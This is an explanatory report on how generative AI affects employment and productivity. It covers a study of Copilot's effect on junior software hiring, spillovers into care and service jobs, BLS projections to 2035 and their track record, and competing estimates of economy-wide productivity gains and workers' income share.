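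One study used the timing of companies' GitHub contract reviews to separate the effect of Copilot from that of companies' hiring plans. A large company usually needs its lawyers, security staff and buyers to approve new software. These people already meet to review the GitHub contract, on dates set before Copilot for companies went on sale in January 2023. Companies with early reviews could therefore buy Copilot sooner more easily, for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans. A year after their review, companies were about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than those still waiting for theirs.

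Technical hiring was 7.6 percent lower at the reviewed companies in the twelfth month. About one in five of them had bought Copilot because of the review, so if Copilot is the only reason for the fall, all of it came from that fifth. Scaling up the quarterly estimates on that assumption gives a 29 percent fall in hiring at those companies, from about 55 technical hires a quarter to 39. They did not lose more staff than before. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40 percent, with no detectable change for experienced ones.

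Several checks support Copilot as the cause. Contract reviews before it went on sale had no effect on technical hiring, and reviews afterward had no effect on the hiring of accountants, which a company-wide hiring freeze would have reduced. The main uncertainty is statistical, since the 95 percent interval for the 29 percent figure runs from a fall of about 61 percent to a rise of about 9 percent. The estimates of the effect on reviewed companies as a whole and of the difference between junior and senior hires are more precise. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, but a finding that Copilot reduces junior hiring does not obviously help to sell it.

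Raymond and Dillon then estimated how much of the hiring slowdown Copilot could explain. Average technical hiring at the companies they studied fell by 29 percent between 2022 and 2024. They attribute 10 percent of that fall to Copilot if they apply only the effect of reaching a review, 19 percent if they count only the companies that adopted because of a review, and 51 percent if they assume that every adopter reacted as those companies did. Interest rates, the end of the hiring boom, tax changes and other uses of AI would have to account for the rest.

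These shares apply to technical staff at large companies, where AI is unusually useful, so they probably overstate its effect on office hiring in general over those years. They may also understate its effect on programmers today, because the study's data end in June 2025, when Copilot mostly suggested code and answered questions. Coding agents that complete whole assignments have spread since then.

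## What happens to physical and service jobs as office work changes?

Economists who measure AI's effect by comparing exposed jobs with unexposed ones assume that AI doesn't affect the unexposed jobs, but it may. A home health aide who never uses a chatbot may face more competition from people who could not get office work, and her employer may use software to set which homes she visits and how long she stays. Families may also have more to spend on her care because their insurance and legal bills have fallen. An electrician may find work wiring a data center. Some of these effects would help workers and others would hurt them, but there is much less evidence on these effects than on office jobs.

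### Competition from people who can't get office work

Office workers who lose their jobs could lower pay in physical and in-person service work by moving into it. If the number of people looking for such work rises by *n* percent, and employers hire η percent more people for each 1 percent fall in pay, then pay falls by roughly *n*/η percent. These occupations hold about 71 million American jobs, and the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) expects office support to lose about 750,000 jobs in ten years. If every lost job sent one person into physical or service work, *n* would be about 1. Assuming η is 0.5, pay would end up about 2 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. That estimate is probably too high, since many of the lost jobs will belong to clerks who retire. If a tenth of all knowledge jobs disappeared and everyone affected moved into physical or service work, pay would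 be about 15 percent lower by the same formula.

If office workers move into physical and service jobs, the added competition for work is more likely to hold down pay in retail, hospitality and home care than in the skilled trades. A bookkeeper can start in a shop or a restaurant within days but needs years of training to become a licensed electrician.

How far the losses spread depends on how easily people change occupation. Carpena and Galle (2026), in *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*, built a model in which workers move when pay changes. In its simplest version, when AI lowers the cost of one occupation's work by 1 percent relative to another's, pay in that occupation falls relative to the other by

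(σ − ψ) / (σ + κ − 1)

percent. Here σ measures how easily machines replace the workers, ψ is the price elasticity of demand for what they produce, and κ measures how easily people switch occupations. If demand responds strongly enough (ψ above σ), pay rises instead. With σ at 2 and ψ at 1, a 10 percent fall in costs lowers relative pay by 5 percent when κ is 1, which means that people are stuck. When κ is 5, relative pay falls by only 1.7 percent. The gap is smaller partly because the people who leave hold down pay where they go. Koca (2025), in *AI Automation and Labor Market Outcomes*, describes the same trade-off, in which switching protects exposed workers at the expense of those AI does not touch.

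Carpena and Galle estimated κ from past changes in who does which job and applied the model to language models. They found substantial effects on pay in less exposed occupations. Real pay still rose in every occupation in the model, because AI made so much of the economy's output cheaper. Administrative workers and scientific technicians gained least.

Fan (2025), in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, expects less movement. AI affects occupations that need similar skills, so a displaced analyst's most natural alternative jobs are also exposed. Fan estimates that workers recover only about 20 percent of their wage losses from automation and AI by changing occupation. A model that ignored this clustering would greatly overstate workers' mobility. Fan therefore expects office workers to bear more of the loss, and cooks and cleaners to face less competition from them. Both models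 estimate mobility from earlier technologies, so it remains uncertain how office workers will respond to AI.

### Where office workers have gone so far

Workers in jobs exposed to generative AI have mostly stayed where they are. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) uses official wage data and online career profiles to compare jobs near the top and bottom of the exposure range in information, finance, professional services and similar industries. Median pay in the more exposed jobs had fallen 4.9 percent behind pay in the less exposed jobs by 2025, and starting pay 10.8 percent behind by 2026. These estimates are larger than those from payroll records, and the starting pay data is partly imputed.

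Workers in the more exposed jobs also became less likely to move straight to another job. The annual rate of such moves fell by 2.8 percentage points, more than a quarter of its earlier level. These workers were no more likely than before to leave and not start another job within 90 days. The data would count a bank clerk who became a barista as one of these leavers if the clerk did not add the café to an online profile. Office workers therefore do not seem to be crowding into physical and service jobs in large numbers so far. These measures miss people who never got an office job, such as the recent graduates of exposed majors who have gone into lower-paying sectors.

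According to The Next Web's *AI is ending older workers’ careers early*, Geoffrey Sanzenbacher of Boston College found that people aged 55 and over in occupations exposed to AI now leave work more often than before ChatGPT's release, and that the increase is in unemployment, not retirement. Some of them will presumably look for work outside the office.

Clerks have the fewest options if they have to change jobs. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, estimated that 26.5 million of 37.1 million highly exposed American workers are in jobs whose holders could, on average, cope well with a move. Another 6.1 million could not, because they have little savings, are older, have narrow skills or live where there are few openings. Most of these 6.1 million are in clerical and administrative jobs, and 86 percent are women.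 If a tenth of them moved into healthcare support, they would add about 8 percent to that workforce. Healthcare support is growing quickly, though, so it could take in many of them over a decade without a fall in pay.

Song, Brand and colleagues, in *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap*, used American survey data from 2018 to 2024 to track where people went after leaving highly exposed occupations that BLS expects to shrink. Of these moves, 38 percent were to another declining occupation and about 28 percent to a growing one. The paper's headline figure, that such people are 5.2 times more likely to enter another declining occupation than a growing one, is a ratio of odds from a statistical model that also compares them with people leaving stable occupations.

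The evidence on pay also does not fit the word "trap" very well. About 41 percent of workers who left declining occupations moved to one where median pay was at least 5 percent higher, compared with 34 percent of those who left stable occupations. Among workers who moved from one declining occupation to another, the share was 30 percent. These estimates are for white workers aged 35 to 56 with a high school diploma. The study sorts destinations by expected growth, so it does not show how many people went into trades, care or hospitality. Most of its data also come from before generative AI spread.

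Workers have not always lost much income when their occupations shrank slowly. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* finds that Swedes in shrinking occupations lost at most about 2 to 5 percent of their earnings between 1985 and 2013. Sweden helps displaced workers more than the United States does, and the decline took decades.

Changes in office work can also hurt physical and service workers without adding competition for their current jobs, because an office job is often the next step up for a warehouse worker or cashier. Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2026) report in *Robotization and occupational mobility* that moves into better-paid occupations have become much less likely since 2000, partly because of industrial robots. If AI removes entry-level office jobs, it could also reduce these workers' chances of moving up. Measures of AI exposure would not count a cashier as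 affected if she stayed in her job because there were fewer receptionist jobs to move into.

### Why pay in the trades, care and hospitality is hard to read

Employment figures alone cannot show whether people who would have taken office jobs have begun crowding into physical and service work. Suppose exposed and unexposed jobs each employ 100 young people, and ten who would have become bookkeepers become baristas instead. Exposed employment falls by 10 percent and unexposed employment rises by 10 percent, a gap of 20 points, although nobody is out of work. The payroll records show a similar split among young workers, but rising demand for nurses and warehouse workers would produce it too.

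Pay data would help distinguish the two explanations. If employers are competing for more care workers, pay in care should rise, but if people are entering care work because office jobs are closed to them, it should fall or grow more slowly. None of the studies above measures this directly. Azar and colleagues cover only knowledge-intensive industries, and studies that compare exposed with unexposed jobs measure only relative pay. If AI lowered pay by 5 percent in offices and crowding lowered it by 2 percent in kitchens, such a comparison would show a 3 percent loss for office workers and none for cooks.

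### Cheaper office work, and who spends the savings

In the first section's example, a tool raised output per clerk by a quarter while demand for insurance files stayed the same. Twenty clerks lost jobs that paid a combined $4,000 a day, or $200 each. Customers saved the same amount because each of the 1,000 files cost $4 less. If they spend that money on restaurants, home repairs or child care, and half of it goes to wages at an assumed $140 a day, it pays for about 14 jobs.

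The number shrinks if insurers keep the saving as profit, or if much of it goes to the company that sells the tool. The new jobs may also be far from the lost ones. Carpena and Galle's finding that pay rises in every occupation depends on this route, and in their model people who did not finish high school gain most. So far the evidence for this route comes mainly from models, and economists would have to see AI lower the prices of office services before they could trace the money further.

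### Building data centers and power supply

Data centers, and the power plants and lines that supply them, need electricians, pipefitters and builders. BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026) projects that utilities will grow 9.8 percent from 2025 to 2035, the fastest of any sector, largely because of demand for electricity, including for AI. But the sector is small, so this adds only 58,800 jobs. BLS expects solar installers to grow by 36.5 percent and wind turbine technicians by 29.5 percent, but together they add fewer than 15,000 jobs. The industry that runs computing infrastructure and hosts data is expected to gain 120,400 jobs, many of them desk jobs. Together, that industry and utilities would add about 180,000 jobs, less than a quarter of the number that office support is expected to lose.

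Those figures leave out most of the construction work. They also compare only 2025 with 2035, so a building boom that peaked in 2029 and ended by 2033 would barely affect them. Such a boom should raise electricians' pay while it lasts, because training more of them takes years, and anyone building a house would then pay more for electrical work. The projections don't cover pay, so they can't be used to test this.

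### Software that sets the shifts

Software can affect manual workers by taking over their managers' tasks instead of their own. Horrigan and Vasilauskas of the Upjohn Institute ranked 2,087 work activities by exposure and found scheduling among the most exposed. Scheduling counts toward the exposure score of the supervisor who draws up the rota, but changes to it also affect the workers on the rota.

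Scheduling software can reduce workers' pay without changing the number of jobs or the hourly wage. If a restaurant schedules ten staff for 400 hours a week, and software that predicts quiet spells cuts 20 of those hours evenly, each worker loses 5 percent of weekly pay. The same software could instead help workers by giving them steadier hours or by cutting unpaid waiting time, as the tool that steered taxi drivers toward customers did. Similarly, tracking every step in a warehouse can push people to work faster than is safe, but it can also show which shelves are too far apart. Firms used scheduling and tracking software long before generative AI, so any additional effect is hard to isolate, and there is little evidence on it so far.

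### The official projections to 2035

BLS projects that American employment will grow 3.5 percent, from 170.3 million in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035. It grew 10.9 percent in the previous decade.

| Occupational group | Projected change, 2025–35 | Main reasons BLS gives |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare support | +13.3% | Aging population, chronic disease |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | +8.0% | Same |
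| Life, physical and social science | +7.5% | Research, including on AI |
| Community and social service | +7.4% | Aging population, demand for care |
| Computer and mathematical | +7.3% | Spread of digital tools and AI |
| All occupations | +3.5% | |
| Production | −0.4% | Automated machinery |
| Sales | −1.4% | Online shopping, AI in sales |
| Office and administrative support | −4.0% | Automation tools, including AI |

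Office support loses 752,100 jobs, the most of any group, while the two healthcare groups provide almost a third of all new jobs. Computer work, the group most exposed to AI, grows at twice the average rate and production work shrinks, so growth does not simply depend on whether a job is done at a desk. Healthcare jobs grow mainly because the population is aging, so their growth is not evidence that AI is pushing workers or spending toward healthcare.

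Highly exposed occupations divide more clearly by schooling. In the previous projections, for 2024 to 2034, those that need a bachelor's degree grow and those that need less schooling shrink. The Upjohn Institute adds that the degree group accounts for nearly 40 percent of all projected job growth. In the same projections, Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic found that growth was 0.6 points lower for every 10 points of observed exposure, but they found no relation using Eloundou and colleagues' β alone. They treat the first result as some support for their measure, since BLS's analysts worked independently. But BLS used the scores of Felten and of Eloundou and colleagues to decide which occupations to examine for effects of generative AI, so the projections and the measure are not fully independent.

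### What the projections assume

BLS assumes that productivity will grow in line with history and that the economy will be at full employment in 2035. It projects the labor force first, subtracts a normal number of people between jobs, and divides the remaining workers among industries and occupations. The 3.5 percent total therefore mostly reflects population and is almost no evidence of whether AI will leave people without work. BLS acknowledges that if AI raised productivity growth equally in every industry, its method would project the same employment and more output.

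AI can change how jobs are divided among occupations, and BLS adjusts its projections for this where it finds convincing evidence. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* places most of these changes in computer, arts and media, business, sales, office and legal work. BLS has no data on how AI will change productivity growth in each industry, so it relies on historical patterns to avoid what it calls highly speculative adjustments.

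Employment could depart sharply from those patterns. If demand for clerical work grows by 20 percent over a decade and output per clerk grows by 25 percent, employment falls by 4 percent (1.20 / 1.25 = 0.96), the same as BLS's figure for office support. If output per clerk grew by 60 percent instead, employment would fall by 25 percent (1.20 / 1.60 = 0.75). In a group of about 19 million jobs, that is a loss of 4.7 million instead of 750,000. Because the projections assume full employment, they would still place the extra four million people in other occupations by 2035, regardless of how little those jobs paid or how long people took to find them. The projections therefore would not show the crowding described above.

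BLS's methods assume that technology will not advance much faster than it has in the past. If it does, BLS states, the methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results". BLS also argues that occupations have usually changed gradually, because employers need time to work out how to use new tools. Even very rapid progress in AI breaks the assumption only once it raises productivity across many workplaces.

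### How earlier forecasts turned out

According to BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation*, its projections for 2014 to 2024 got the direction of change right for 86 percent of occupational groups. Predicting growth for every group would have been right for 82 percent, since 18 of the 22 major groups grew. BLS also compared its projections with a naive rule under which every occupation keeps its share of all jobs. BLS's errors for the major groups added up to 9.6 percentage points of employment, compared with 11.5 for the rule. Its projections were clearly more accurate than the rule for office support and less accurate for healthcare support, though changes in classification complicate such comparisons.

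The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projected far too few jobs in some industries that rely on physical work. Its *Industry Projections Evaluation* shows that the agency expected 4.8 million jobs in transportation and warehousing in 2024, but there were 6.7 million. BLS expected manufacturing employment to shrink, but it grew. Construction had 1.3 million more jobs than projected.

BLS projections have long been cautious in this way. Veneri (1997) found that BLS had correctly projected the direction of change to 1995 for all nine major occupational groups, but had projected too few jobs in six. Rosenthal (1999), in *The quality of BLS projections*, concluded that accuracy had not improved over time. Massenkoff and McCrory judge that the official forecasts have added little to a straight-line extension of past trends.

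Forecasts of mass automation have mostly overestimated job losses. In an article for the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, Michael Handel tracked 27 occupations that well-known works on robots and AI had described as vulnerable. The table lists some of them.

| Occupation | Projected change, 2008–18 | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | +22.2% | +49.4% |
| Customer service representatives | +17.7% | +32.0% |
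| Freight, stock and material movers | −0.8% | +27.5% |
| Heavy truck drivers | +12.9% | +8.9% |
| Computer programmers | −2.9% | −41.3% |
| Telemarketers | −11.1% | −50.9% |
| All the named occupations together | +7.8% | +7.5% |

BLS projections came very close on total employment but missed widely on individual occupations, with some too high and others too low. Programmer employment fell steeply years before ChatGPT, probably in part because employers began classifying similar work as software development. The best-known estimate, by Frey and Osborne, put 47 percent of American jobs at high risk of automation within a decade or two. Handel calculates that losses on that scale would mean a fall of about 25 percent a decade. Only 9 percent of jobs in 1999 were in occupations that shrank that fast over the next 19 years. Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs machines could take over, not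 net job losses, but many readers took the figure as a prediction. An earlier estimate classed about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable to offshoring, but a decade later employment in most of those occupations had kept growing.

Translators and customer service agents are now among the occupations best suited to generative AI, so their growth up to 2018 is weak evidence that they are safe today. The historical record is more useful for judging how far off official projections can be. Heppner (2025), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, finds that BLS has historically understated the total change in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. For example, the number of data scientists rose by 553 percent when BLS had projected 23 percent. If BLS is understating the fall in office support to the same degree, the loss by 2035 would be between 1.5 and 2.3 million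 jobs, even if the pace of technological change stays the same.

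## How large can the economy-wide gain be when much work is untouched?

BLS assumes that productivity will keep growing about as fast as it has in the past. Generative AI could make that assumption wrong only if its savings on particular tasks are large relative to the whole economy, including work such as cooking, driving and lifting patients. Estimates of the total gain over ten years differ nearly thirtyfold, mostly because of a few inputs.

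### Share times saving

Suppose a country spends $100 billion a year on production, including $20 billion on tasks AI can help with. If AI cuts the cost of those tasks by 30 percent, the same output costs $94 billion. The saving is 6 percent, which is the affected share of costs (0.2) times the saving on them (0.3). The freed labor and equipment can make more things, so output rises by a factor of 100/94, or about 6.4 percent.

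The economist Charles Hulten showed in 1978 that this multiplication gives the effect of a small improvement on the whole economy's productivity. The result holds no matter how workers and spending shift afterward, as long as markets had already put resources to roughly their best use.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, applied the method to AI in a 2024 working paper, later published as *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He multiplied four numbers:

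- AI can help with 19.9 percent of the economy's tasks by value, according to the ratings of Eloundou and colleagues.
- Firms will find it profitable to use AI on 23 percent of those tasks within ten years.
- AI saves 27 percent of the labor cost of those tasks, about midway between the results for Noy and Zhang's writers and for Brynjolfsson and colleagues' support agents.
- Labor makes up about 57 percent of the tasks' total cost, and the rest is mostly equipment.

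The product is 0.007, a gain of 0.7 percent over ten years. Acemoglu's upper figure is slightly lower, at 0.66 percent, or less than 0.07 percent a year. He reduces it to 0.53 percent because he expects AI to save less on tasks that depend on context than on the easy tasks tested in the experiments.

These figures measure total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and equipment. Output per hour rises more, because firms that become more productive also buy more equipment. The usual long-run rule is to divide the gain by labor's share of costs, which turns 0.66 percent into about 1.2 percent.

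The 23 percent is the weakest of the four numbers. Acemoglu took it from a study by Svanberg and co-authors on computer vision, which estimated how often an image recognition system would cost less than the workers who now do the same task. A firm has to pay engineers to build such a system, whereas an office worker can start using a chatbot for the price of a subscription. The top two numbers imply that AI will affect 4.6 percent of the economy's tasks within a decade. American workers already used generative AI in 6.3 percent of their working hours in the second quarter of 2026. This comparison suggests that 23 percent is too low, although hours of use are not the same as profitable tasks.

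### Where the higher estimates come from

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses the same method and gets about 20 percent over ten years. It keeps Acemoglu's 19.9 and 57 percent, drops the 23 percent, and replaces the 27 percent saving with a productivity gain of 175.1 percent. That last number comes from experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, in which each year of progress in AI models cut completion time by about 8 percent. The researchers projected that trend five years ahead and used the result as the average for the decade. Changing one input at a time shows how much each matters:

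| Change to the calculation | Multiplication | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's four numbers | 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 | 0.7% |
| Firms use AI on every exposed task | 0.199 × 0.27 × 0.57 | 3.1% |
| The saving is also 63.6 percent instead of 27 | 0.199 × 0.636 × 0.57 | 7.2% |
| The same saving enters as a 175.1 percent productivity gain | 0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 | 19.9% |

The bottom two rows describe the same tool. A worker who produces 175.1 percent more per hour needs 1/2.751, or 36.4 percent, of the old time for each task, a saving of 63.6 percent. For a small improvement, multiplying by either figure gives nearly the same result, since a 5 percent saving and a 5 percent gain are almost equal. For a large one, Hulten's result no longer applies, and choosing a figure means assuming how much more of the cheaper work people will buy. More than half of the 20 percent depends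 on that assumption.

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) estimates time savings from the company's own usage records. Claude judged how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would have taken without AI and how long they took with it. By its estimates, the average task would have taken a person about 90 minutes, and using Claude cut that time by about 80 percent. Extrapolated to the whole economy, these savings would raise annual growth in American output per hour by 1.8 percentage points for a decade. The time-saving formula from the first section gives about the same result for an 80 percent saving on a fifth of all working time. Acemoglu's share of exposed tasks is therefore large enough to produce Anthropic's total, and the two estimates differ mainly over how much time AI saves and how widely firms will use it.

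The 80 percent is probably too high as an average for exposed work. Claude estimated the task times without data on how long people later spent checking or redoing its work. People also presumably choose to use a chatbot for the tasks it does well. Gend's *ChatGPT, Claude and Productivity*, a post by an AI vendor, reports that Anthropic later lowered its estimate of the gain to about 1.0 point a year after allowing for tasks on which Claude fails. That is still roughly eight times Acemoglu's estimate in the same units.

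### The limit set by untouched work

Suppose that AI makes 40 percent of all work, measured by time, twice as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes 20 hours for the touched part and 60 for the rest, 80 in all. Output per hour rises by 100/80, or 25 percent. If the touched part took no time at all, the 60 hours would remain and output per hour would rise by 67 percent. The time-saving formula from the first section gives the general case. If a share *s* of working time becomes *A* times as fast, output per hour rises by a factor of

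1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*A*)

and can never exceed 1/(1 − *s*) times its old level, however good the tool. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used the argument in 1967 to show why adding processors speeds up a computer less than one might hope.

The formula can be used to check ambitious forecasts. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, told Feng (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*, that he does not expect the 10 percent annual growth that some in Silicon Valley hope for. Ten years of such growth would multiply output per hour by 2.6. By the formula, at least 61 percent of present work would then have to take no time. On the widest count in the section on exposed jobs, 54 percent of American working time goes to tasks that a language model could speed up. Halving the time those tasks take would raise output per hour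 by 37 percent, or about 3.2 percent a year over a decade.

All this assumes that the economy needs the two kinds of work in fixed proportions. A hospital does, more or less, since it can't replace missing nurses with extra paperwork. In other cases customers can switch. A manufacturer might send fewer sales representatives on the road and make more videos, and a household might spend more on games and less on restaurants. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is roughly the percentage by which people shift their purchases toward one thing, relative to another, when its relative price falls by 1 percent. Output per hour is then multiplied by

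(1 − *s* + *s* × *A*^(σ − 1))^(1/(σ − 1))

or by *A*^*s* when σ is exactly one. With 40 percent of work touched, the gains are:

| How easily the two kinds of work replace each other | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | No time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (σ = 0) | 25% | 56% | 67% |
| With difficulty (σ = 0.5) | 28% | 89% | 178% |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | 32% | 151% | no limit |
| Easily (σ = 2) | 40% | 360% | no limit |

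The assumption about substitution changes the answer by only 15 percentage points for a tool that doubles speed, but it matters more than anything else in the calculation when a tool makes work ten times as fast. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* multiplies the share by the productivity gain (0.4 × 100 percent = 40 percent), which gives the same result as the bottom row, so it in effect assumes easy substitution. Studies of broad sectors, such as goods and services, usually find an elasticity below one. This favors the top two rows, at least for substitution between desk work as a whole and physical and in-person work as a whole.

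### Baumol's cost disease

When people cannot easily replace one kind of work with another, the kind whose productivity grows slowly takes up a growing share of the economy. William Baumol and William Bowen described this in the 1960s in a study of the performing arts. A Beethoven string quartet still takes four players about half an hour to perform, as it did in his day, while a factory worker now produces many times as much per hour. Few people would become musicians if the pay had stayed at its old level, so orchestras have to raise pay roughly in line with other employers, even though their players produce no more than before. As a result, concerts get more expensive compared with factory goods.

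The same thing can happen with office work and care work. Suppose office work starts at 40 percent of jobs and becomes twice as productive every decade, while all other work stays as it is. Suppose also that everyone earns the same wage and that people want the output of both kinds of work in fixed proportions.

| | Office share of jobs and spending | Share of all other work | Growth in output per hour over the previous decade |
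|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 60% | |
| After 10 years | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| After 20 years | 14% | 86% | 14% |
| After 30 years | 8% | 92% | 8% |

Office tools improve as fast in the third decade as in the first, but overall growth is two thirds lower because the tools then apply to a much smaller share of the economy. The price of care relative to office work doubles every ten years. After 30 years the country still produces 54 percent more per hour and can afford more of everything, including care, so "disease" is a misleading name for this.

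The pattern would reverse if people could easily swap one kind of work for the other, with office work taking a growing share of spending as it got cheaper. The healthcare growth in BLS's projections is weak evidence for Baumol's mechanism because it mostly reflects an aging population.

### Could the calculations be too low?

The calculations above estimate how much cheaper today's tasks will get. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical reply, goes through four ways AI can raise productivity in Acemoglu's model. His figures cover automation and help with existing tasks but leave out new tasks. This omission matters because a product that nobody makes yet has a zero share of costs, so multiplying that share by the saving gives zero, however valuable the product turns out to be. In 1990, the same method would have shown no gain from web search. As the section on productivity trials described,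 some of Microsoft's engineers already use AI agents for work they would never have started otherwise.

Acemoglu responds that new tasks can also be harmful. For example, designing software that manipulates people online adds to measured output without making anyone better off. This is a fair concern about GDP, but it doesn't show that useful new tasks will be rare. New tasks also need workers, and if those workers come from existing jobs, the gain is only the difference in value between the new work and the old.

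Research is the most serious reason to think the totals are too low. American spending on research and development is about 3.5 percent of GDP, so a tool that halved its cost would add less than 2 percent to output by the usual multiplication. But research makes the rest of the economy more productive, and its effects build up over time. If faster research raised annual productivity growth from 1 to 1.5 percent, output per hour would be 5 percent higher after ten years than it would otherwise have been, and 16 percent higher after thirty. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, note that AI already appears to be speeding up research directly. Their examples are the apparent solution of the Navier–Stokes problem (one of mathematics' million-dollar prize questions), the use of the protein model AlphaFold, and AI tools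 that help build better AI.

Research also includes tasks that AI has not reached. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites the economist Charles Jones, who argues that hard-to-improve research steps become bottlenecks, as in Baumol's account. If, hypothetically, designing a drug took four years and testing it in patients took eight, instant design would bring drugs to market only 50 percent faster. The paper also describes a model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks, as long as AI takes over further research tasks quickly enough. The disagreement is therefore about how fast the untouched share shrinks. AI's progress on proofs and programs gives little indication of how fast it will speed up trials or factory construction, because proofs and programs need no laboratory.

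Physical automation would ease this limit by reaching work that the tools leave untouched. With 40 percent of work touched, making the tools ten times as fast instead of twice as fast raises the gain from 25 to 56 percent under fixed proportions. Keeping them at twice as fast but extending them to half of the remaining work raises it to 54 percent. A modest robot that worked in many jobs could be worth about as much as a very large improvement in office software. But robots are still few and rarely earn back their cost, so this gain is more likely in the 2030s than in the next few years.

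### What the productivity figures show so far

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.4 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026). The initial estimate, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was 2.1 percent. Growth in single quarters varied far more, with annual rates of 0.3 percent in the first quarter (Quartz, 2026), 2.1 percent in the second and 4.9 percent in the third. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts average growth over the current business cycle, which began at the end of 2019, at 2.2 percent a year.

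Growth over the past year is only slightly above the average of a cycle that began three years before ChatGPT. These figures can't test Acemoglu's estimate, because they are too noisy to show a gain of about 0.1 points a year. They are more useful for judging Anthropic's estimate of 1.8 points, which would bring growth to about 3.3 percent if added to the 1.5 percent that Furman uses as a starting point. The economy has not sustained that rate, but this doesn't refute Anthropic's estimate, which assumes use will spread over a decade.

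Furman told Feng in July 2026 that AI had perhaps added a total of 0.5 percentage points to productivity since 2019. An estimate based on current use would be higher. If AI saved 27 percent of the time on work that now takes 6.3 percent of all hours, output per hour would be about 2.3 percent higher. Part of the difference may be because people spend the saved time on things that are not counted as output.

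In Furman's explanation, some firms have hired people to work out how to use AI and have so far gained nothing, so their productivity has fallen. Most have barely begun, and perhaps a tenth have found uses that bring good returns. To illustrate with invented figures, if productivity rose 10 percent at firms producing a tenth of output and fell 5 percent at firms producing another tenth, total productivity would rise 0.5 percent. Economists call a dip in productivity followed by a climb a J-curve. Furman expects productivity growth to rise from about 1.5 to about 2.5 percent a year, which would leave output per hour roughly 10 percent higher after a decade than it would otherwise be. The extra percentage point a year matches Anthropic's lower figure.

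Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Feng that he saw no AI miracle in the numbers. Output per hour can rise because each worker has more equipment, even if labor and equipment are used no more efficiently. Mihov calculated that added equipment explained the growth in 2024 and 2025. For 2026, he found that total factor productivity, which measures how efficiently labor and equipment are used, was falling. He spoke before the strong third quarter, so his result for 2026 may not hold, but that quarter doesn't affect his finding for the two earlier years.

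Carollo and colleagues also find that AI has had a small effect on overall productivity so far, and think the recent pickup mostly reflects causes that predate generative AI. Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, takes the same view in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026). The Fed economists still think large and lasting effects are likely.

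AI has raised demand more than productivity. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that building data centers had raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. The effect is small because about three quarters of the extra investment is spent on imports. Furman left AI's direct effect on productivity out of the simulation and called the signs of it "debatable and not large."

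### The share of income that goes to workers

If AI took over tasks without a matching rise in pay, workers would receive a smaller share of income, and that share is at a record low. Pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and 2026 may become the only year since 1929 with a share below half (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026). A separate Bureau of Labor Statistics measure, which covers businesses outside farming and includes an estimate of what the self-employed earn for their labor, fell to 52.8 percent in the second quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026).

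At least seven of the eleven points in that decline since 2000 came long before ChatGPT. The Bureau's measure stood at 63.9 percent in early 2000, and *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that it has mostly stayed between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. AI could have contributed to the last few points, but higher profits from any other cause would lower the share in the same way.
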